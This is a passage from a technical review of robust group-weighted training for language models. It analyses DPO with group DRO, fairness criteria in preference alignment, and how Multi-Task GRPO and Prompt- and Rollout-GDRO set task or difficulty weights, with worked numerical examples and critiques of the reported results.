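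*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids part of this problem by not comparing reward levels across groups. It computes each answer's advantage, its score relative to the average, within the reward structure of the answer's own preference group, so adding a constant to one group's rewards makes no difference. However, the method does not aim to help the worst group.

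*APPA* (2026) criticises both MaxMin-RLHF and Ramesh and colleagues' group robust preference optimisation for concentrating each update on the worst group, and instead gives every group an adaptive weight. The criticism fits MaxMin-RLHF better, since group robust preference optimisation trains on all the groups, although their weights can become very unequal. *MPO* (2025) objects that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

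### When disagreement looks like neglect

The DPO loss depends on how consistently people choose, but does not depend on the level of the rewards. Suppose that 90% of the people in group A prefer the same answer in each pair, compared with 60% in group B. The lowest possible losses are then 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. If the current losses are 0.60 and 0.68, group DRO shifts weight to B, although B's loss can fall by only 0.01 and A's can fall by 0.27.

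In the extreme case, a group chooses at random, and its expected loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero. If all the groups judge the same pairs and the model does not know who is asking, keeping every margin at zero minimises the worst-group loss, so the model learns nothing from anyone's choices. Two groups with exactly opposite preferences produce the same result, whatever their sizes. If one group were ten times the size of the other, training on the average loss would instead teach the model to give the majority's choice a probability of 91%.

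Naming the group in the prompt solves much of the problem of opposite preferences, because the model can then answer each group differently. It does not stop a group with random preferences from attracting weight. MaxMin-RLHF may have a similar weakness. Mukherjee and colleagues derived that its worst-off group is the one whose ideal answers are most spread out, as measured by entropy. This can hold only if the groups' rewards are on a suitable common scale, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group's reward is lowest without changing the entropy.

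Subtracting a baseline for each group would correct for different levels of disagreement, but any estimated baseline brings risks. *TPO* (2026) instead makes DPO robust to changes in the preference labels and prompts within each group, as well as in the group weights. Its robustness to changed labels stops the margin from growing without limit and making the model overconfident, so a few mistaken choices should do less harm. But this does not help determine whether a high loss comes from noise or from a preference that the model has failed to learn.

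Ramesh and colleagues also propose minimising a mixture,

(1 − χ) × weighted average loss + χ × worst-group loss,

where χ is between 0 and 1. A smaller χ limits the influence of a noisy group but also weakens the protection for a minority with a real grievance.

### Which idea of fairness?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their objective with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which favours raising the lowest utility. Other rules can favour different answers. Suppose a model must choose one of three answers for two groups of equal size, and the figures below measure how much each group values each answer.

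| Answer | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average | Lowest value | Larger shortfall from a group's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 22% |

Answer 1 has the highest average and answer 2 the highest minimum. Answer 3 does best if the aim is to keep each group close to the best it could get. Group A loses almost half of its possible value under answer 2 so that group B can gain 0.10 over answer 1. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may accept that trade, but that judgement does not follow from the mathematics of group DRO.

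Pairwise choices also leave out how strongly people feel. If 60% of users slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the second may have the higher average value even though it loses the vote. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure the loss from this missing information by distortion. A group's distortion is the average value it would get from the best fixed distribution over answers, chosen with full knowledge of people's preferences, divided by the average value it actually gets. A distortion of 1 matches that benchmark, and higher values are worse.

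Their method, GLHF, serves different answers to different users and limits the distortion in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, the limit approaches

(k / 2) × (e^k + 1) / (e^k − 1),

where k measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. It is 1.08 for k = 1 and 5.0 for k = 10. More reliable choices make the guarantee weaker because they carry less information about intensity. A person who always picks the better answer does so whether the difference is large or small. Brodkey and colleagues proved that no method can give a better guarantee for all cases from one choice per person.

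Brodkey and colleagues tested the methods on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained each method on one simulated choice per person in the training set and measured the results on the ratings of people outside it. The average worst-group distortion over six overlapping groups was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for an existing method that fits one distribution to the whole population. Choosing among the coffees with equal probability gave 1.12, so the existing method left the worst group further from its benchmark than no training. In a second test, with simulated ratings of six fixed answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for the existing method.

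This is a strong argument for serving groups separately when their wishes conflict, but doing so requires knowing which groups each user belongs to. The tests also involved choosing from four coffees or six finished answers, so no language model had to write anything.

### Ranking answers and writing them

A model may rank given answers perfectly fairly and still not write good ones. The DPO loss depends on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when both probabilities fall. If training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 with β = 0.1. That is slightly lower than in the earlier example, where the chosen answer became twice as likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than either of the two compared. Raising a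 group's weight increases the pressure to rank its pairs correctly but does not control where that probability goes.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy that fits the true preferences exactly is also the best policy for the reinforcement learning problem. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older reinforcement learning approach. These results show that training on existing preference pairs can improve writing on average, but not that the group with the lowest loss receives the best answers.

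MaxMin-RLHF addresses the objection more directly, because it is trained and tested on answers the model has written. It therefore relies on the reward models to score new text correctly. The penalty for moving away from the reference model helps keep the answers close to the kind that annotators compared. However, the reward model is least reliable for a small minority, as the low minority scores in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests suggest.

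## Can group weights be set from the loss in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a developer can measure how often the model solves each task, but group DRO takes its weights from the training loss. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The GRPO loss can be zero both when the model solves every problem in a task and when it solves none.

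### How GRPO turns scores into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical problems. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several rollouts for each one from the current model.
2. Score every rollout, for example with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. From each score, subtract the mean score of the rollouts for the same prompt, then divide by their standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
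4. Change the parameters so that tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantages become less probable.

Suppose the model answers a prompt four times and only the first answer is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in any bad steps on the way to a right answer.

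An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each rollout's score with the prediction of a second network, which is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO uses the mean score instead, which saves memory and computation. The original GRPO experiments used 64 rollouts per prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the model. In Waterbirds, the 56 images of waterbirds on land stay the same throughout training, but in GRPO only the prompts are fixed, and the model writes new answers after each update. *DeepSeekMath* illustrates the benefit of using new answers with a simpler method that trains only on correct ones. Answers from the current model and from the starting model worked about equally well at first, but answers from the current model worked clearly better later. The drawback is that how much the model can learn from a task depends on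 how well it already does on that task.

### Success and failure can have the same loss

Let ρ be the probability of a rollout under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For G rollouts with advantages A₁, …, A_G, GRPO tries to raise

(1/G) × (ρ₁A₁ + … + ρ_G A_G),

and the loss is minus this quantity. The full version also limits how far each ratio can move from 1, to prevent very large updates.

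Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the objective is the mean advantage. Since step 3 subtracts the mean score, the advantages for each prompt sum to zero, so the loss is zero for any set of scores.

| Scores | Problems solved | Advantages | Loss before the update | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0 | Favours the first answer |
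| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |

In the first row, the model can still learn when the loss is zero, because the gradient depends on how the objective changes as the ratios move away from 1. But the loss can't be used to compare tasks. Group DRO's original update multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss), which here is exp(0) = 1, so the weights never change.

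Measuring the loss after an update does not solve the problem. Suppose the update in the first row raises the probability of the right answer by 10% and lowers that of each wrong answer by 5%. The loss falls to −0.065, while a prompt that the model always solves still has a loss of zero. Group DRO would then shift weight away from the task that the model is learning and towards tasks that it can already do or cannot do at all.

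Other versions of the loss are not always zero, but they do not measure performance either. Some include a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user asked why the reported loss stayed at zero during training. Someone pointed out in reply that the final loss, 0.000022, almost exactly matched the KL divergence multiplied by β = 0.04, and that the gradients were not zero, so the model was learning. With this loss, group DRO would give the most weight to the tasks on which the model had moved furthest from the reference model. The trl library now leaves out the penalty by default, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

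A common variant averages over all the tokens instead of first averaging within each rollout, which gives longer rollouts more influence. If the right answer in the first row has 100 tokens and each wrong one has 200, the loss before the update is 0.25. If the right answer has 300 tokens and each wrong one has 100, the loss is −0.58. The model solves the same share of problems in both cases.

*Multi-Task GRPO* gives this ambiguity as a reason not to set group weights from the GRPO loss, and reports finding no earlier discussion of the ambiguity. It also addresses a second problem, which would remain even if the weights were right.

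### Prompts that produce no gradient

When all the rollouts for a prompt have the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the parameters. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With four rollouts, this is 19% for a task that the model solves 5% of the time and 88% for one that it solves half the time. Suppose group DRO gives the two tasks equal weights, and so equal numbers of prompts. The harder task supplies only 17% of the usable prompts and the easier one 83%. More rollouts reduce the imbalance but cost more computation:

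| Rollouts per prompt | Usable prompts, 5% task | Usable prompts, 50% task | Harder task's share of usable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 88% | 17% |
| 8 | 34% | 99% | 25% |
| 16 | 56% | almost 100% | 36% |
| 64 | 96% | almost 100% | 49% |

When the model solves a task 95% of the time, its rollouts are usually all correct, which causes the same problem as the usually all-wrong rollouts of a task it solves 5% of the time.

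*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme example from school-level maths problems. With one prompt format and no worked examples, a model of about 1 billion parameters gave the right answer only 0.08% of the time. A set of eight rollouts would be entirely wrong 99.4% of the time, so about 40 of every 6,400 sets would be usable. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3% and the share of usable sets to 80%.

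*DAPO* (2025) describes a training recipe that discards prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The recipe has several other parts, including a looser upper limit on the probability ratios. In a test on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, the other parts together raised accuracy from 30% to 42%, and adding the filter raised it to 50%. The filter was added last, so its contribution might have been different in another order.

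Filtering fills the batch but does not restore the balance between tasks. In the example with four rollouts, 17% of the prompts in a filtered batch would still come from the harder task and 83% from the easier one. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a similar criticism of filtering within a single task, where it favours problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more rollouts for hard prompts instead.

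Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not solve the problem either. *Prompt replay* (2026) shows that the improvement a prompt can produce is then limited in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%. Hugging Face's documentation warns that the division can introduce a bias related to difficulty, but that without it the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the rewards. This matters when tasks use different scoring rules. *GoLongRL* (2026), which combines four kinds of score in one training run, describes the central challenge as making such rewards produce gradients of comparable size.

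A lack of usable prompts only partly explains why hard problems improve slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt contributed to an update in runs with eight rollouts. The prompts that were hardest to learn contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But all 156 hard prompts contributed at least once in the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Giving hard tasks more usable prompts may therefore help less than the arithmetic suggests.

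### Setting the weights from rewards

Multi-Task GRPO trains the model with the GRPO loss but sets the group weights from each task's average reward. If J₁(θ), …, Jₘ(θ) are the average rewards on *m* tasks, its strictest version looks for parameters that

maximise min { J₁(θ), …, Jₘ(θ) }.

This is the group DRO objective with rewards in place of losses. An average reward distinguishes success from failure, and it is still meaningful even though the model generates new rollouts after every update.

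The algorithm gives each task a number ξ and computes the task's weight q as exp(ξ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tasks. Each step then subtracts

β × q × (the task's reward − the weighted average reward)

from ξ, where β is a step size. Tasks with below-average rewards therefore gain weight. If two tasks have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, equal weights and β = 1, the weights become 0.43 and 0.57 after one step.

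In a test with three tasks, this strict version put almost all the weight on whichever task was the worst, then switched abruptly when another became worse. It gave one of the tasks almost no weight after the early steps. Such extreme weights are likely because, for any given model, putting all the weight on the worst task gives the lowest weighted average.

*Multi-Task GRPO* also considers a softer objective, which allows the rewards of any two tasks to differ by up to ε. This leads to a penalty on unequal weights. With two tasks, however, the worst-case weights can still change suddenly, because they stay equal while the reward gap is below ε and move entirely to the worse task once the gap exceeds ε.

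The method the paper recommends takes account of how much each task is improving. After each update, it computes

signal = improvement + λ × reward,

where the improvement is the change in the task's GRPO objective during the update. Tasks with a low signal gain weight. Suppose task A has a reward of 0.3 and an improvement of 0.10, while task B has a reward of 0.4 and has stopped improving. With λ = 0.2, the signals are 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B, so B gains weight. With λ = 1.2, they are 0.46 and 0.48, and A gains weight because its reward is lower. A large λ therefore favours the worst task and a small one favours tasks that are improving slowly.

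Setting the weights from improvement alone would bring back the original ambiguity, because a task whose answers are all right and a task whose answers are all wrong both have an improvement of zero, and only the reward term distinguishes them.

Rewards also have a version of the irreducible-loss problem. If some of a task's reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model cannot reach a reward of 1, and a worst-task objective may keep giving that task weight after it has stopped improving. Adding the improvement term makes this worse, because it also gives more weight to a task that has stalled. Multi-Task GRPO does not subtract a baseline for each task.

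*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) uses such a baseline for simulated robots. Its method minimises the largest gap, across tasks, between a target reward and the current one. The target is estimated from the highest reward seen so far, but this makes the gap look small if the robot is stuck at a low reward. The method therefore starts with the highest possible reward as the target and switches to the observed one only after the robot succeeds often enough. It also penalises weights that are far from equal. For gaps g₁, …, gₘ, the preferred weights are proportional to exp(ηg₁), …, exp(ηgₘ). If two tasks have gaps of 0.6 and 0.1, the worse task gets 73% of the weight with η = 2 and 99% with η = 10. On standard robot benchmarks, this method achieved a higher worst-task reward than existing ways of choosing tasks,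 but the tests did not include language models.

### Making the batch match the weights

Multi-Task GRPO's weights set how many usable prompts each task should have in the next batch. The method generates rollouts, removes prompts whose rollouts give no gradient, and samples again for any task left with too few.

To avoid many rounds of sampling, it keeps an estimate of the share *d* of prompts it has to discard from each task. It multiplies the task's share of new prompts by 1/(1 − *d*), with this factor capped at 5, and rescales the shares. In the earlier example with four rollouts, the factors are 5 for the harder task and 1.14 for the easier one, so the harder task supplies about 48% of the usable prompts in the first round instead of 17%. If a task still has too few usable prompts after a fixed number of rounds, the batch can fall short of the intended proportions.

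### Three tasks, then nine

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out who has which property from a list of clues. In the ARC tasks, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a new string. All the puzzles were of medium difficulty, and the model wrote 72 rollouts per prompt. The table gives results, in per cent, for two existing methods and for versions that use only one part of Multi-Task GRPO.

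| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive weights only | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Balanced sampler with equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

With both parts and λ = 0.25, worst-task accuracy rose to 58.8%, and *Multi-Task GRPO* reports that average accuracy was also higher than with existing methods. The balanced sampler with equal weights gained 24 of the 28 points over ordinary GRPO, so most of the gain does not require adaptive weights. Each task had 200 test problems, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The differences of two to six points between DAPO, the sampler and the full method are therefore much less certain than their lead over ordinary GRPO.

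The version with only adaptive weights shows why the sampler matters. It gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC supplied only about 0.45 of the usable prompts. In another test, the method still used filtering and resampling but did not enforce the task proportions. ARC's weight rose to compensate, from 0.43 to 0.63, but its share of the batch fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%.

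The extra sampling made each step about 10% slower than in DAPO. After 80 hours of training, Multi-Task GRPO with λ = 0.2 still had a worst-task accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 43.2% for DAPO and 34.5% for ordinary GRPO. It reached 50% in 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98 hours.

The second experiment treated easy, medium and hard versions of the same puzzles as nine separate tasks, with eight rollouts per prompt. With λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO. Raising λ improved accuracy on the worst task, hard Zebra puzzles, but lowered average accuracy. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, the model did better than with DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones.

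Training on one kind of puzzle after another gave a worst-task accuracy of at most 41.1%. The result depended on the order of the puzzle types, and the model lost some of its earlier skills when training moved to the next kind.

A simpler way to stabilise the weights is to pull every ξ towards zero. On three tasks, this matched the recommended method's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average, mostly because it did better on Countdown. On nine tasks, its worst-task accuracy was lower than that of the recommended method with large λ, and a strong pull towards equal weights made it worse than DAPO. The evidence for the improvement term is therefore stronger with nine tasks than with three.

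### Larger models and other subjects

The third experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark. ARC was the worst task, with an accuracy of 15.0% under ordinary GRPO, 25.0% under DAPO, 33.1% under Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.05 and 37.6% at λ = 0.2. The λ = 0.2 result is 12.6 points above DAPO, a larger lead than in either experiment with the smaller model. Multi-Task GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy in about 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 for DAPO.

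A further test used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and questions from four sciences. Multi-Task GRPO reached a worst-task accuracy of 45.8%, the highest of any method tested. The comparison uses the training step at which each method's worst-task accuracy peaked. Several of the other methods got worse after their peak, but Multi-Task GRPO did not.

A program can check the answers to all these tasks, and *Multi-Task GRPO* does not establish whether the method works on tasks without a reliable check. The method is also designed to protect only the tasks in the training mixture. A model can earn a reward for its final answer despite faults such as the needless searches that Yang and colleagues found, so two tasks with the same reward may not be equally well learned.

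Average reward also measures success with a single try. Earlier research cited by Park and colleagues showed that GRPO can leave a model less likely than before training to solve a problem when given many tries. Park and colleagues found that when this happens, the model also concentrates on answers that were already probable. Weights based on average reward would not reflect this decline.

Prompt-GDRO, from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), groups reasoning problems by difficulty rather than by task.

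### Equal shares can still have unequal influence

Even if every task supplies the same number of usable prompts, some can have much more influence on the model because their gradients are larger. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured this by training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling the tasks equally often and tracking the squared length of each task's average gradient.

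In a mixture of programming, Countdown, mathematics and questions about financial reports, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter model. In a mixture of three mathematical tasks, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others. Its gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as large, as if arithmetic had a learning rate 5.7 times as high. If arithmetic were mixed with just one task whose gradient was 5.7 times smaller, that task would need 85% of the weight to have the same influence.

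Larger gradients did not lead to larger improvements, which might have justified them. Programming had one of the smallest increases in reward in the first mixture. Arithmetic had the smallest increase in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn about it.

Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, which should have raised average accuracy if gradient size were a good guide to how much a task could improve. Average accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and mixture, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the other. They concluded that gradient size is not a reliable guide to learning gains, but did not claim that such sampling always does harm.

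Gradients can mislead when used to compare how much two tasks can still improve. Suppose the loss on a task is (a/2)x², where x is the distance from the best parameter value and *a* measures how steeply the loss rises. The squared gradient is then 2a times the loss. If two tasks are both 0.1 above their lowest loss, but *a* is 1 for one and 10 for the other, their squared gradients are 0.2 and 2. A falling gradient within one task indicates that less improvement remains, but a comparison between tasks also depends on *a*, which is unknown for a real model.

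Wu and colleagues found no simple statistic that could replace the gradient. Within a task, rollouts with larger advantages tended to have larger gradients, but tasks whose advantages had the same average size had very different gradients. Reward and the length of prompts or answers did not explain the differences either. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the network's last attention block, though they found the same pattern when they checked other blocks of one model.

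The sampler in Multi-Task GRPO counts usable prompts, so it does not correct for gradient size. The method's adaptive weights may do so indirectly. If the model learns a task slowly because the task's gradients are small, the reward stays low and the task gains weight. But a task with large gradients can also have a low reward, as programming did in some of Wu and colleagues' runs, and giving it more weight would increase the imbalance. Wu and colleagues suggest adjusting the gradients directly, but did not test a way of doing so.

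## Does it help to group reasoning problems by difficulty?

Tasks are convenient groups, but a task can contain both problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. This grouping needs no labels, and problems change groups as the model improves. The researchers propose two methods, which they tested separately. Prompt-GDRO gives some groups more weight in each update, and Rollout-GDRO gives some groups more rollouts.

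### Sorting problems by the model's record

Each time a problem comes up, the model tries it eight times. The problem gets a mark of 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. The average of its recent marks estimates pass@8, the chance of solving the problem within eight tries. This average places the problem in one of ten bins, each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A problem changes bins only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that chance variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth. With a margin of 0.03, for example, a problem in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 would move up at 0.33.

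Pass@8 spreads out the hard problems and squeezes the easier ones together. If the tries are independent, the scale corresponds to these success rates:

| Pass@8 | Success rate on a single try |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 1.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.3% to 8.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 8.3% to 25% |
| Above 0.9 | Above 25% |

Nine of the ten bins therefore cover problems the model solves on at most a quarter of its tries. A problem it solves 30% of the time is in the same top bin as one it always solves.

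The estimates are also rough. With 14,100 problems and 256 in each batch, one pass through the data takes about 55 steps, so each problem comes up about seven times in 366 steps. After a problem has come up twice, its average mark can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The runs trained on four rollouts per problem, not eight, so the marks may measure the chance of success within four tries.

Panaganti and colleagues number the bins from 0 to 9 but are inconsistent about which end is hard. They define bin 0 as having the lowest pass@8, and so the hardest problems, but they describe it as solved tasks in one figure caption and call the highest bins the hardest in another. They must have intended the definition, because they repeat it when they analyse the weights, and because the 8-billion-parameter model's problems moved from bin 0 to bins 8 and 9 as it improved. Applying the definition reverses some of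 their conclusions. Prompt-GDRO's weights shifted towards bins 6 to 8, which hold problems that the model solves on roughly 11% to 25% of single tries, rather than towards the hardest problems.

### How Prompt-GDRO sets the weights

Each update has four steps:

1. Average the loss over the problems from each bin in the current batch.
2. Update the bin's smoothed score to 0.88 × the old score + 0.12 × the new average.
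3. Set the bin's weight to exp(0.65 × score), with a maximum of 15.
4. Multiply the advantages of all rollouts in the bin by this weight.

The weights in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm depend on the sum of all past losses, whereas these weights depend on an average of recent losses. If two bins had fixed losses of 1.0 and 0.2, the ratio of their weights would settle at exp(0.65 × 0.8) = 1.7 instead of growing without limit.

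Prompt-GDRO therefore optimises a softened version of the worst-group loss. For *B* bins with losses L₁, …, L_B and a step size η, this version is

(1/η) × log( exp(ηL₁) + … + exp(ηL_B) ).

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the method's objective exceeds the highest bin loss by at most log(B)/η, where B is the number of bins. With ten bins and η = 0.65, that bound is 3.5. An error rate ranges from 0 to 1, so for losses on that scale the bound is too loose to show much about how closely the method follows the worst bin.

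The weights also apply to each problem, not to each bin's average. Suppose one bin holds 90% of the problems and another holds 10%, and each problem in the smaller bin has three times the weight. The smaller bin then has 25% of the total influence, whereas group DRO with the same weights would give it 75%.

To keep common bins from dominating, the runs divided each bin's loss by its share of the batch. But this can give a bin more weight just because it is rare. If two bins had the same average loss of 0.05, one with 2% of the batch would get a weight of 5.1 and one with 50% would get 1.07, although their problems are equally hard by this measure.

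### What did the score measure?

Panaganti and colleagues define the loss in step 1 as the negative of the GRPO objective, plus 0.001 times the KL divergence from the original model. Before an update, the GRPO term is zero, so only the KL penalty remains. Even if the divergence were 1 in a bin with 1% of the batch, dividing the loss by that share would give a score of 0.1 and a weight of 1.07. Weights so close to 1 are hard to reconcile with the concentrated band of high weights that Panaganti and colleagues describe moving across the bins.

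In a footnote, they also allow the negative of the average reward as the loss. That loss would measure performance, but they do not say whether the runs used it, so it is unclear which loss produced the reported weights.

Using the reward would cause another problem, because the model learns least from the bin with the lowest reward. The rollouts in that bin are usually all wrong, so their advantages are zero and multiplying them by 15 has no effect. A strict worst-case rule would put all the weight on this bin, and the model would learn almost nothing.

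The reported weights did not do this. Early in training, they favoured bins numbered higher than those that held most of the problems, and higher-numbered bins hold easier problems. Dividing each bin's loss by its share of the problems could explain this. The runs gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose bin 0 holds 60% of the problems and has an average reward of −1, while bin 6 holds 3% and has an average reward of −0.75. The losses are 1 and 0.75, but after division they are 1.7 and 25. The weight would go to bin 6 because it is rare, and its problems would happen to be more useful for training.

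### A guarantee for groups that stay still

The theoretical support for Prompt-GDRO comes from a no-regret argument. A player's regret is how much worse it does over a whole run than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. Here one player chooses the model's parameters and the other chooses the group weights. If both have low average regret, the average of the parameters over the run comes close to the lowest possible worst-group loss. Panaganti and colleagues bound the expected gap after T steps by

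D²/(2aT) + aG²/2 + log(B)/(ηT) + ηM²/8,

where *a* is the model's step size, D limits the distance between parameter settings, G limits the size of the gradients and M limits the losses. The first and third terms shrink as training continues, but the others shrink only if the step sizes do. With η = 0.65 and losses between 0 and 1, the last term stays at 0.08 however long training lasts.

The proof assumes convex losses, and Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks trained with GRPO do not meet this condition. The proof also assumes fixed groups, but in the runs bin 3 contains different problems at different times, so there is no fixed worst-group loss for training to approach.

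Aiming to improve the worst group also means something different when problems are grouped by the model's success rate. Bin 0 always has a pass@8 below about 0.1, because a problem leaves the bin once the model solves it more often. If the model learns 90 of the 100 problems in bin 0, the remaining ten still have a very low success rate, so worst-group accuracy has not improved.

The number of problems in bin 0 is a better measure of progress. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still had about 45% of the problems in bin 0 at step 605, while the 8-billion-parameter model had almost none there at step 430. Without the same figures for ordinary GRPO, it is unclear how much of this progress came from the weights.

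### More rollouts for noisier problems

Rollout-GDRO leaves the weights alone and chooses between 2 and 12 rollouts per problem for each bin, with an average of four. More rollouts make the gradient estimate less noisy. Let *q* be a bin's share of the batch, *v* the noise from a single rollout and *n* the number of rollouts per problem. The aim is to

minimise the sum of qv/n over the bins, while keeping the sum of qn equal to the average budget.

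One more rollout per problem in a bin reduces the noise by about qv/n² and uses q of the budget. At the best allocation, the reduction per unit of budget, v/n², must be the same in every bin, since otherwise moving rollouts between bins would reduce the noise further. If we call this common value μ, then n = √(v/μ), so the number of rollouts per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's noise, v.

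For example, suppose two bins each hold half the problems, with noise levels of 1 and 9. With four rollouts per problem, the total is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 9/4 = 1.25. The square-root rule gives each problem two rollouts in the first bin and six in the second, which lowers the total to 1.00 while keeping the average at four rollouts per problem.

In practice, the noise is unknown and the number of rollouts must be whole. Rollout-GDRO therefore uses a bandit method to learn how many rollouts work well in each bin, and applies a penalty per rollout that rises when the budget is exceeded. The main description again uses the GRPO loss as the signal, which would have the same weakness as in Prompt-GDRO. A later remark by Panaganti and colleagues names the variance of the rewards or advantages as the practical signal, which fits the derivation better.

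With right-or-wrong scoring, the variance of the reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The square-root rule therefore gives a problem with a 50% success rate 2.3 times as many rollouts as one with a 5% success rate, and problems that the model never solves get the minimum. The model needs extra rollouts to get any right answers on hard problems, so the allocation with the least noise may not improve the model most.

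Panaganti and colleagues estimate that Rollout-GDRO reduced a measure of noise by 23% to 37% compared with equal allocation. They also report that some problems received up to ten times as many rollouts as under equal allocation, but with a maximum of 12 rollouts per problem and an average of four, a problem could receive at most three times as many.

Another of their figures needs a similar correction. They report that at step 300, over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's budget went to bins that held less than 20% of the problems. Even if each of those problems got 12 rollouts and every other problem got two, those bins would receive at most 60% of the budget. They probably added up the rollouts per problem across the bins without weighting by the number of problems in each bin.

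### Results on mathematics problems

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on the 14,100 problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives results in per cent. The single-try figures are unweighted averages of six benchmark scores, each based on eight answers per problem.

| Model size | Measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
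| 1.7 billion | Pass@8 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 1.7 billion | Single try | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| 4 billion | Pass@8 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 4 billion | Single try | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| 8 billion | Pass@8 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| 8 billion | Single try | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

Prompt-GDRO improved pass@8 by 9.0% to 13.1% in relative terms, and Rollout-GDRO improved it by 9.2% to 10.6%. Across both methods, the absolute gains were 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Single-try accuracy also rose, by 2.5 to 5.6 points. Both methods beat GRPO on all six benchmark scores at every model size, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

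The size of the gains is less certain. The results come from each run's best checkpoint, with no repeated runs or error bars. For the smallest model, over half of Prompt-GDRO's average single-try gain came from one benchmark, MATH 500, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.2%. The main comparison is only against ordinary GRPO, so it does not show whether the new methods do better than filtering out prompts that produce no gradient.

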